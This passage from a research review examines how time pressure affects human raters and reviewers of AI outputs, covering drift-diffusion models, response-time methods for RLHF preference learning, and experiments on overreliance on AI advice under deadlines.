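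In other experiments, such instructions seem to affect more than the threshold. *Vision for the blind* re-examined an experiment on judging the direction of moving dots, where these extra effects were common. The researchers suspected that they came from the standard model, which treats evidence as arriving at full strength immediately, although the eye needs about 400 milliseconds to take in the motion. A version in which the evidence built up gradually fitted the data better and reduced the extra effects, but didn't remove them.

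*Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* discusses why haste might lower the drift rate. One possibility is that the quality of evidence improves during a single decision, so fast choices rest on the poorer evidence that arrives early. Another is that people in a hurry keep track of the time, which takes attention away from the task. If reviewers do the same, a visible countdown might worsen their evidence as well as make them stop sooner.

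The idea that early evidence is poorer seems especially plausible for AI outputs. If a persuasive opening comes well before the faulty step, a reviewer's drift rate could be below zero for the first minute and well above zero afterwards. A little more time could then make her judgement less accurate, although a lot more could improve it. The model with a constant drift rate cannot represent this pattern.

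### From split-second choices to long reviews

Psychologists developed the model for tasks much shorter than reviewing AI outputs, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists its four central assumptions: people accumulate information continuously, they decide in a single stage, the parameters stay constant over time, and the task is fast. Researchers have also applied the model to a task that takes several seconds, but reviewing AI outputs often takes much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged AI conversations for helpfulness or harmlessness and spent an average of just under a minute on each.

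Longer texts take longer still. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven people needed a median of 5.2 minutes to compare two 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities. In that time they read, compared passages and filled in a form. A reviewer of computer code may also run tests, and a single failed test can settle the judgement at once. None of this is much like a steady flow of evidence in a single stage, so it would be a mistake to use the formulas to set a timer in minutes, though the three cases are still useful for working out whether extra time should help.

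The simplest way to adapt the model is to add a fixed "non-decision time" for taking in the material. A moderate cut in the total time can then remove most of the time left for deciding. Suppose that reading an output takes 4 units of time and deciding takes another 3.05. If a timer cuts the total by about 30 per cent and the reviewer still reads everything, she has only 0.92 units left to decide. In the model, her accuracy falls from 88 to 73 per cent.

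### Quick choices and strong preferences

Some researchers use the same model to learn how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater usually just picks the better of two answers, which doesn't show how much better she thinks it is. For such choices, the drift rate *v* stands for how much more the rater values one answer than the other, and no longer relates to correctness. A rater with a strong preference should reach her threshold quickly.

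If a choice of answer A counts as +1 and a choice of answer B as −1, the average choice is tanh(*av*) when the same or similar people choose many times. Dividing this by the mean decision time, (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), gives *v*/*a*, the strength of the preference (*v*) relative to the threshold (*a*). The choices alone give a different quantity, 2*av*, which corresponds to the gap in scores that a standard reward model learns.

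Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this ratio to learn preferences across many pairs of options. They showed that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, for example, people choose the better option 98.2 per cent of the time if *v* is 2 and 99.8 per cent of the time if *v* is 3. Telling these rates apart reliably would take hundreds of choices, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33 units.

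For the same reason, more careful raters don't always provide more information. In simulations that used only choices, raising the threshold at first made it easier to identify the best option, but eventually made it harder. When raters almost always pick the same answer, their choices no longer show how much better it is. Adding decision times improved the results throughout.

Li and colleagues then took three datasets of real human choices and response times, and fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant. They used these models to simulate new choices and response times, and gave a learning program a fixed amount of time to find the option that each simulated person valued most. The program made fewer mistakes in all three datasets when it used response times as well as choices. However, the simulated people follow the model by design. The researchers warn that real response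 times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies.

### Learning from pairs that people see only once

The ratio needs a mean response time for each pair, but in RLHF people often see a pair only once. A developer can train a second model to predict the mean time, but errors in its predictions then distort the estimated preferences. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, devised a training rule that is less sensitive to these errors. Let *Y* be the choice, *T* the observed time, *t* the predicted mean time, *r*₀ a rough first estimate of the preference, and *r* the final estimate. With the threshold set to 1, the rule chooses *r* to minimise the average of

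(*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*)².

If *r*₀ equalled *r*, the predicted time *t* would cancel out, leaving (*Y* − *rT*)², which contains only the observed time. Because the first estimate is imperfect, a small error in the predicted time still has some effect, but much less than it would without the correction.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times, including those in their test on Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. For that test, they also simulated the choices, using an existing model of people's preferences. Their rule estimated preferences more accurately than a standard method that used only choices. In a separate simulation with an unknown threshold, a version of the rule reduced the mean squared error by 29 to 50 per cent, depending on the threshold. It also reduced the value lost by picking the wrong option by 14 to 20 per cent, but a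 simpler method that used response times did about as well on that measure.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies less on the exact formulas. Its method sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. It compares times only within a group, such as a single rater's work, so a naturally slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences about everything. People's speeds differ greatly. In the study of 450-word stories, their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds.

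In simulations, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a standard reward model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The method performed poorly when it used the workers' real response times to estimate how strong a preference was, and did much better when it used agreement between raters instead. The version that used agreement scored 3 percentage points higher than the standard method on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

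The researchers suggest that the MultiPref times were uninformative because they included the time raters spent stating how strong their preference was, rating several qualities and justifying their choices. If so, response times might still be informative with a simpler form. But many raters use forms that are at least as complicated, so this failure is more relevant to current practice than the successes with simulated times.

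### When raters disagree

Two papers from 2026 use response times to deal with differences between raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that choices pooled from many people can misrepresent their average preference. Suppose 70 of 100 raters slightly prefer answer A (*v* = 0.5) and 30 strongly prefer answer B (*v* = −2). With a threshold of 1, A gets about 52 per cent of the choices, even though the average *v* is −0.25, which favours B.

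Dividing the mean choice by the mean time doesn't solve this, because it would also favour A. Echenique and colleagues instead give fast choices a large weight and slow ones almost none. They proved that with the right weights the result approaches the true average preference as the data grow, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The researchers estimate that threshold from how rare very fast choices are, since people with a high threshold seldom decide at once.

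The method was tested on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices by 98 people, who chose between a small reward today and a larger one up to a year later. It estimated how the group as a whole weighed money against delay. With 5,000 choices, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target (1 means exactly the same direction) was about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for a method that used only choices. The improvement was small because choices alone already did very well.

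Whether strong preferences should count for more is also debatable. On matters of taste, there is a case for giving more weight to people who care a lot. But on a factual question, a rater may answer quickly because she is sure of something false, and the method would then give her mistake extra weight.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study how to predict a new person's choices from a few examples without retraining the model. In simulations, using response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent for people whose preferences were unlike those in its training data. But for people with familiar preferences, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent.

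The team also used real response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. After 16 examples from people outside the training group, GPT-2 predicted 70.5 per cent of choices correctly with response times and 63.1 per cent without them. With four examples, the figures were 60.5 and 58.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

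| Work | Simulated times | Real human times |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fewer mistakes in finding the best option | Used only to fit the simulations |
| Sawarni and colleagues | More accurate estimates of preferences | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Same accuracy with 61–83% of the data | Poor results on language model answers |
| Echenique and colleagues | More accurate average preferences | Slightly better on money and delay |
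| Sun and colleagues | Better for unfamiliar people, slightly worse for familiar ones | Better on food choices |

Real response times have helped only in studies of choices about money and food, which take little reading. The only test that used them on answers from language models failed. Response times may still be useful for training these models, but a company would need to show this on its own rating task before relying on them.

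### What a timer does to the measure

All of these methods depend on the link between speed and preference, and a timer can break it. Suppose that raters prefer answer A with a *v* of 0.5, and a new time limit makes them halve their threshold. Their preference hasn't changed, but the estimates of it do:

| | No time limit (threshold 2) | Time limit (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who choose A | 88% | 73% |
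| Mean decision time | 3.05 | 0.92 |
| Strength estimated from choices and times (*v*/*a*) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Strength estimated from choices alone (2*av*) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When raters hurry, the estimate that uses response times doubles, because fast answers count as evidence of strong preferences. The estimate from choices alone halves, because hurried raters agree less often. Both errors would be fairly harmless if every rater had the same threshold for every comparison. All the estimated preferences would then be too strong or too weak by the same factor, so their order would stay the same and engineers could correct the scale.

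The estimated order of preference strengths can change when the data mix different time limits. For example, raters might compare one pair of answers with a *v* of 0.5 under a time limit, with a threshold of 1, and another pair with a *v* of 0.8 without a time limit, with a threshold of 2. The estimates from choices and times are 0.5 and 0.4, so the weaker preference looks stronger. The estimates from choices alone are 1.0 and 3.2, which are in the right order but make the second preference look 3.2 times as strong as the first, when it is 1.6 times as strong.

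The method of Echenique and colleagues has a similar weakness. They proved that if thresholds vary, their simplest estimate of the shared threshold settles on the lowest one in the data. Adding some hurried raters to a mostly unhurried group could therefore lead the method to treat everyone as hurried and give too little weight to the unhurried raters' slower choices. The researchers' remedy is to estimate a separate threshold for each known group, such as each type of task or interface. A company could do this for each time limit if it records which limit applied to each rating.

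ResponseRank allows a similar correction. If engineers compare speeds only among ratings by the same person under the same time limit, lowering the threshold equally for all those ratings doesn't change the expected order of their speeds. Grouping ratings by person alone wouldn't be enough if that person worked on both timed and untimed projects.

Multiplying the two estimates in the table cancels out the threshold. The product is 2*v*² in both columns, so halving it and taking the square root recovers the true *v* of 0.5 with or without the time limit. This formula requires many choices between the same two answers, which RLHF data seldom contain. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a method based on it also performed less consistently than their simpler ratio.

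None of these corrections fully accounts for a strict deadline. Some raters may keep their usual threshold until the last few seconds and then guess, so no single threshold describes their work. If the platform discards expired tasks, it will lose mostly weak preferences, because those take longest to settle, and raters will seem more decided than they were.

Reading time can also distort the estimate from choices and total times. If reading adds 4 units to the 3.05 that an unhurried decision takes, the estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.11, so preferences between long answers would look weaker than equally strong preferences between short ones. Li and colleagues found that ignoring non-decision time did little harm in their simulations, but they assumed that it was the same for every choice a person made. Echenique and colleagues point out that longer answers are harder to compare, and suggest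 including this effect when modelling the drift rate.

Cleaning up the recorded times can also remove time spent thinking. *PERSONAJUDGE* excluded pauses of more than 30 seconds so that its figures would reflect active work and not breaks. But someone who stops scrolling for 40 seconds may be thinking about a difficult comparison. Without that pause, she would seem to have decided quickly, and a method that infers strength of preference from response times would wrongly rate her preference as strong.

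## Do rushed people accept more wrong answers from AI?

Rushed people sometimes accept more wrong answers from AI, but experimental results are mixed. They usually make more mistakes, with or without an AI's help. Whether they also defer to the AI more is less certain, and seems to depend on when they see its advice and which part of the task they have less time for.

Rushed people may accept more wrong answers because they defer more to the AI or because they are worse at telling good advice from bad, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that someone with plenty of time follows an AI's advice 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. If rushing makes her more deferential, she will follow more of both, perhaps 90 per cent of the right advice and 57 per cent of the wrong. If rushing only makes her worse at telling good advice from bad, she might follow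 72 per cent of the right advice and 51 per cent of the wrong. She accepts more wrong answers in both cases, but in the second she need not trust the AI more than before.

Overreliance means following an AI when it is wrong. Psychologists also use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from an extended cognitive reflection test (CRT), each with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4o beside it. Hidden instructions made the model give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could use the chat as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

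Shaw and Nave's first study tested 359 people in a university laboratory, with no time limit. Those who had access to an AI chat opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chat solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0 per cent when the AI was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also 11.7 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

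The figure of 79.8 per cent exaggerates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, but it averages over everyone who had the chat, including those who never opened it for a given puzzle. If a wrong answer affected only the people who saw it, it lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 points.

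For their second study, Shaw and Nave recruited 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online, and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chat on six puzzles and had to solve one more, placed at random among them, without it.

| | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles solved with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
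| Puzzles for which people opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right answers from the AI that people followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers from the AI that people followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, by 14 points without the AI and 13 points with it. But it did not make them consult the AI more often, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often as people with no limit did. Some popular accounts of this research report the opposite, that time pressure makes people surrender to AI. The paper's theoretical section may have encouraged this reading, because it lists time pressure among the conditions that make surrender especially likely. Shaw and Nave predicted that the limit would increase reliance on the AI, but their data did not support this.

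The largest change in how people used the AI was that they followed fewer of its right answers. At face value, this suggests that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than more inclined to defer to the AI. However, the difference between the effects on right and wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.102).

Late answers make the result harder to interpret. Shaw and Nave counted them as wrong, and someone who reads the AI's answer but runs out of time can't follow it. If late answers count as not following the AI, and they account for the whole fall in following right answers, then about 16 per cent of the people who opened the chat would have run out of time. Among those who finished, the share following a wrong answer would be about 86 per cent, up from 74.6. This is an extreme case, but the study can't rule out a rise in deference among people who met the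 deadline.

Another way to gauge deference is to see how much a person's accuracy depends on the AI's. Among the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice, those without a limit solved 80.0 per cent of the puzzles when the AI was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. With the limit, they solved 71.3 and 12.1 per cent. The gap was 60 points without the limit and 59 points with it, so the AI's answers made as much difference to hurried people as to unhurried ones. (These people chose to use the chat, so they may not be typical.)

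A correct AI raised people's scores but did not reduce the effect of time pressure. Across Shaw and Nave's pooled studies, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when the AI was right. Shaw and Nave also argue that a correct AI protects people from time pressure, but the evidence for this is only that hurried users whose AI was right solved far more puzzles than unhurried people who had no AI.

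### Rewards and feedback

The third study tested whether rewards and feedback would lead people to catch more of the AI's mistakes. It had 450 online participants and no time limit. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent.

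People got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If each decision to follow the AI counts as an approval, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. They did not reject more of its right answers, as they would have if they had merely become suspicious of the AI. Still, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even with money at stake and a running record of the AI's mistakes.

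The study can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people received both. This matters to employers because they can always pay for accuracy but can give immediate feedback only on items whose right answer is already known. The study also doesn't show whether either would help people who have only 30 seconds.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that time pressure increases deference. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. They saw each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules for which medicines would work, so they had all the information they needed to find the right answer. One medicine was best, and the second-best earned half a mark. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time,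 the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, and gave a brief reason.

Some participants saw the AI's advice together with the question. Others chose a medicine before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. A third group got a random mix of both formats and questions with no advice, and a fourth group never saw advice. Time pressure came from an overall countdown and a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned red at zero and then counted into negative numbers, but there was no penalty for running over.

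The researchers first had 159 people work four five-minute shifts, with timers on in every other shift. When the advice came first, people followed 56 per cent of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations with the timers and 51 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked against the timers kept up their speed in the shifts without them, which made those shifts a poor comparison. If raters behave the same way, relaxing a deadline may not slow them down immediately.

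In a second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
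| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timers raised overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.008) when the advice came first, but by only 8 points when people had to answer first, an increase Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. Overreliance fell slightly in the group that got a mixture of the two.

The study doesn't report how often people followed the AI's best advice, but the scores allow an estimate. When people saw the advice first, the timers lowered their average score by three points. The AI recommended the best medicine for 60 per cent of the aliens, and choosing another one lost at least half a mark. Even if every lost mark came from those aliens, people could have followed the best advice at most about ten points less often than without timers, unless they improved elsewhere. They followed the poorer advice, given for the other 40 per cent, 18 points more often, so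 they still followed the AI slightly more often overall. The timers therefore made people defer to the AI more, as well as making them worse at telling good advice from poor.

Hurried people's reliance on the AI was also fairly sensible. Following it every time would have scored 70 per cent. Without it, unhurried people scored 66 per cent and hurried people only 51 per cent, so hurried people had much more to gain by copying it. The measure of overreliance also includes the second-best medicine, which did treat the alien. A hurried person who confirmed that the AI's suggestion would work, and moved on without looking for a better one, counts as overrelying on it. A rater who accepts a tolerable answer for lack of time to find its flaws does much the same thing, but approving something false is a more serious mistake.

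People's tendency to overrely on the AI was quite stable. Those who overrelied more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so more in the last ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly, so an employer would learn more from watching how someone handles a few planted errors than from giving them a questionnaire.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

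All of these participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real image-recognition model, very accurate on about half the images and sometimes badly wrong on the rest.

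The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 estimates, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong second estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Nineteen of these cases happened with the countdown and 19 without it, out of 280 estimates each. In another 29 cases, the AI's correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake.

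Time pressure had no visible effect on how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. But the resulting estimates were further off, by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

This finding about severity rests on only 19 cases in each condition, and the size of the error varied widely between cases. The 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, treating the cases as independent, so it could well be due to chance. The finding about frequency is just as uncertain, because 19 cases are too few to detect a moderate increase.

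The figure of 7 per cent is also hard to compare with others. It is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who received wrong advice must have been higher. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI, since an expert who estimates 27 per cent one week may estimate 23 per cent two weeks later.

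### How much weight people give to advice

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI, whether or not they crossed the 25 per cent line. The usual measure for this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert's first estimate is 20 per cent, the AI's is 40 and her final estimate is 30, she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. If she moves away from the AI's estimate, to 10 per cent, the weight is −0.5.

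The researchers used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the expert moved by that distance plus the distance left between her final answer and the AI's. In the first example it also gives 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, by about 0.06 for each step on a four-step scale of years in the job. The countdown therefore increased reliance about as much as one step less experience would.

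However, the variant ignores whether people move towards the AI's estimate or away from it. The expert who goes from 20 to 10 when the AI's estimate is 40 gets a weight of 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it. An expert who ignores the AI but happens to answer 25 the second time also gets 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent from one round to the next, so the countdown could raise the average weight even if nobody trusted the AI more.

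A separate analysis predicted the experts' final estimates from their first estimates and the AI's, and gave a similar result. The AI's estimate had a coefficient of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the coefficient for the experts' first estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis takes direction into account, but noisier first estimates would predict the final ones less well, which could still inflate the AI's coefficient.

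*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports a different bias in the same experiment. Experts generally followed the AI more closely when it agreed with a mistake they had already made alone. This bias was weaker under the countdown, even though the experts relied on the AI more overall.

Giving more weight to the AI was reasonable for these experts. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Rushed experts with the AI were therefore slightly more accurate on average than unrushed experts without it.

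### Less time to look, or less time to reconsider

People who get AI advice on a task need time to study the item and time to weigh the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these separately in two tasks, one on spatial reasoning and one on estimating how many objects were shown. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer.

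People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to make the final decision. They tended to stay with their first answers, and changing an answer takes time because a person has to understand the AI's suggestion and decide that it is better. The effect of cutting the time to study the item depended on the task.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only how long people could look at the faces. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and said whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing the verdict improved people's accuracy at all three viewing times, and most at two seconds.

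The extra reliance is reasonable, because someone who has seen two strangers' faces for only two seconds has little evidence of her own and should give more weight to a system that is right 12 times out of 13. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell at every viewing time, but it did not fall significantly more at the shorter ones. Each block contained only two system errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. An earlier version with an easier set of faces found no significant effects.

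In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) applied pressure to the whole task. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people do barely better than guessing. Participants judged each review alone, saw an AI's verdict that was wrong half the time, and then made a final decision. In one part of the session, they earned the 50-cent bonus for a right answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

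Some participants also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written to justify the AI's verdict, right or wrong. In that group, time pressure made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. This pattern fits a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong better than it fits deference to the AI. Under time pressure, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, although the timer allowed 30.

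Across all groups, however, pressure was reliably linked in Haduong and Smith's statistical models only to accepting wrong advice, not to ignoring right advice. Those models also covered another kind of pressure, in which people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. With ChatGPT's explanations, the threat of losing money seemed to make people use the advice worse. Participants in this experiment never learned whether their answers were right. The contrast with Shaw and Nave's third study hints that the feedback there may have helped more than the money, although the tasks were very different.

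### When following the machine is a good idea

Research on older kinds of automation produced a similar disagreement. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice and colleagues, 2008) is often cited for the finding that people depend on automation more when rushed. A follow-up, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), had people look for targets in images from a simulated drone with the help of an automated detector. Those with less time were more likely to follow the detector, which improved their performance when it was highly reliable and worsened it when it was unreliable.

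According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), time pressure helped because people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable detector and did worse than it would have done alone. People under time pressure followed the detector and did at least as well as it did. The benefit was smaller when targets were easy to find, presumably because people then need less help.

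In two experiments reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), time pressure never improved overall performance. People searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an automated aid. When the aid gave its advice before the search, time pressure reduced performance by about as much as it did without an aid. When the advice came after the search, time pressure reduced performance only for people without an aid. People with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

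Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice's work as evidence that time pressure increases reliance on automation, and Rieger and Manzey's as evidence that it reduces it. These findings conflict less than this suggests, because Rice and colleagues measured how often people went along with the machine, while Rieger and Manzey's main results concern how well people performed. People can follow a machine more and still perform worse if they lose more by searching badly than they gain from its help. In another experiment with luggage, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent. Most of the extra errors were missed banned items. People were slightly less accurate with the automated aid than without it.

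Whether deference is a fault also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a person follows 80 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice, and that these figures rise to 90 and 57 per cent under time pressure. Suppose also that rejecting right advice always leads to a mistake and rejecting wrong advice never does.

| Out of 100 pieces of advice | Right decisions, unhurried | Right decisions, hurried | Wrong advice followed, unhurried | Wrong advice followed, hurried |
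|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 50 times | 70 | 66.5 | 20 | 28.5 |
| AI right 95 times | 79 | 87.7 | 2 | 2.9 |

With the better AI, deferring more leads her to make nearly nine more correct decisions in every hundred, but she also follows over 40 per cent more wrong advice. This could suit a doctor who wants the right diagnosis as often as possible. It is bad for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, since there is no need for a person to agree with an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. A company that judged its reviewers by overall accuracy would see the rushed ones improve even as they let more of the AI's mistakes through.

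### Why the experiments disagree

Whether rushed people accept more wrong answers probably depends a good deal on whether they see the AI's answer before giving their own. In the drift-diffusion model, a head start towards one answer matters more when a person hurries, and the head start is towards whichever answer came first, the AI's or her own. The table uses a drift rate of 0.5 towards the truth, a head start of 0.5, and thresholds of 2 (unhurried) and 1 (hurried).

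| What she sees or does first | Quality of the AI's advice | Follows it, unhurried | Follows it, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the AI's answer | Right | 94% | 90% |
| Sees the AI's answer | Wrong | 21% | 54% |
| Gives a wrong answer of her own | Right | 79% | 46% |
| Gives a right answer of her own | Wrong | 6% | 10% |

When the AI's answer comes first, hurrying greatly increases how often she follows wrong advice. When her own answer comes first, hurrying mainly stops her from accepting help. This matches the large rise in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues found when advice came first, the smaller one when people answered first, and Cao and colleagues' finding that people with less time to reconsider followed the AI less. It also matches the people in Haduong and Smith's experiment who used ChatGPT's explanations worse in both directions. Rosbach and colleagues' experts had given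 their own answers two weeks earlier, but on the day they saw the AI's estimate with the image, so the head start would have favoured the AI. (Nobody fitted the model to these experiments, so the match is only suggestive.)

The model needs an addition to explain the face-matching results, since Hua and colleagues' participants answered first and still relied on the AI more after a shorter look. The time limit restricted how long they could see the faces, but not how long they could think about the advice. People with less evidence for their first answer have less reason to defend it, so its head start should be smaller. Shaw and Nave's puzzles fall somewhere in between. People read the puzzle before deciding whether to open the chat, and some would already have had an answer in mind. A single 30-second limit covered reading, thinking and chatting, so it could have pushed people towards the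 AI's answer but also left them too little time to use it.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. In the alien task, people could check a recommendation against the rules on the screen, but this took time, so a deadline removed a check that would have worked. Few people can tell whether a hotel review is fake, however long they take, so a deadline prevents fewer useful checks. With the CRT puzzles, the AI's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and even unhurried people followed it about three-quarters of the time. That left less room for time pressure to increase overreliance than in the alien task, where it started at 41 per cent.

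Some of the disagreement arises only because studies measure errors differently. Suppose 20 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and an estimate counts as an error if it crosses a 25 per cent threshold. An expert who says 30 per cent under the influence of an AI makes one error. If a countdown makes her say 50, she still makes one error, though a much larger one, and studies that score answers only as right or wrong can't detect the change. An expert who moves from 60 to 45 per cent on an AI's bad advice has relied on it heavily, but she hasn't crossed the threshold, so this standard counts no error. The size of errors may matter as much as their number when AI outputs are on a rating scale, but not when a reviewer simply approves or rejects them.

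Time pressure reduced accuracy more consistently than it increased deference to the AI. It made unaided people less accurate at CRT puzzles, alien prescriptions, tumour estimates and luggage searches. When people had an AI, the loss was sometimes smaller, and occasionally too small to detect, because time pressure didn't affect the AI's own accuracy. Deference clearly rose in the drone task and in the version of the alien task that showed the advice first, and it probably rose among the pathologists. It stayed about the same in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and fell when Cao and colleagues gave people less time to reconsider.

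### Errors in ordinary chatbot tasks

In most of these experiments, the AI gave a single verdict or number, but people who work with a chatbot may exchange several messages with it and receive pages of text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) watched 77 people use a GPT-4 chatbot to take a survival quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and recorded how many ended up in people's work.

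People who let more errors through tended to skip the task's instructions at the start, copy whole sections of the chatbot's replies, and keep going back to the chatbot instead of working independently. Some of them had doubts and asked it follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway. Those who let fewer errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

Everyone worked under the same time limits, so the study can't show what a tighter limit would have done. The limits were short enough that people needed the chatbot's help to finish. Skipping the instructions and copying whole sections both save time, so a deadline would plausibly encourage them. If so, people under time pressure could miss more errors in long tasks, even if their opinion of the AI didn't change, because they would read less of what it wrote. But careless people may also skim without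 a deadline.

The AIs in these experiments were either specialised systems or language models from the GPT-4 generation, and in several experiments the researchers chose which answers would be wrong. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, so people have more reason to defer to them and fewer chances to learn when they shouldn't. The remaining errors may also take longer to find than a wrong answer to a CRT puzzle. A 2026 version of the alien experiment might give people long answers from a current model, nearly all of them correct, and vary reading time and decision time separately.

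## Do rushed judgements get trained into models?

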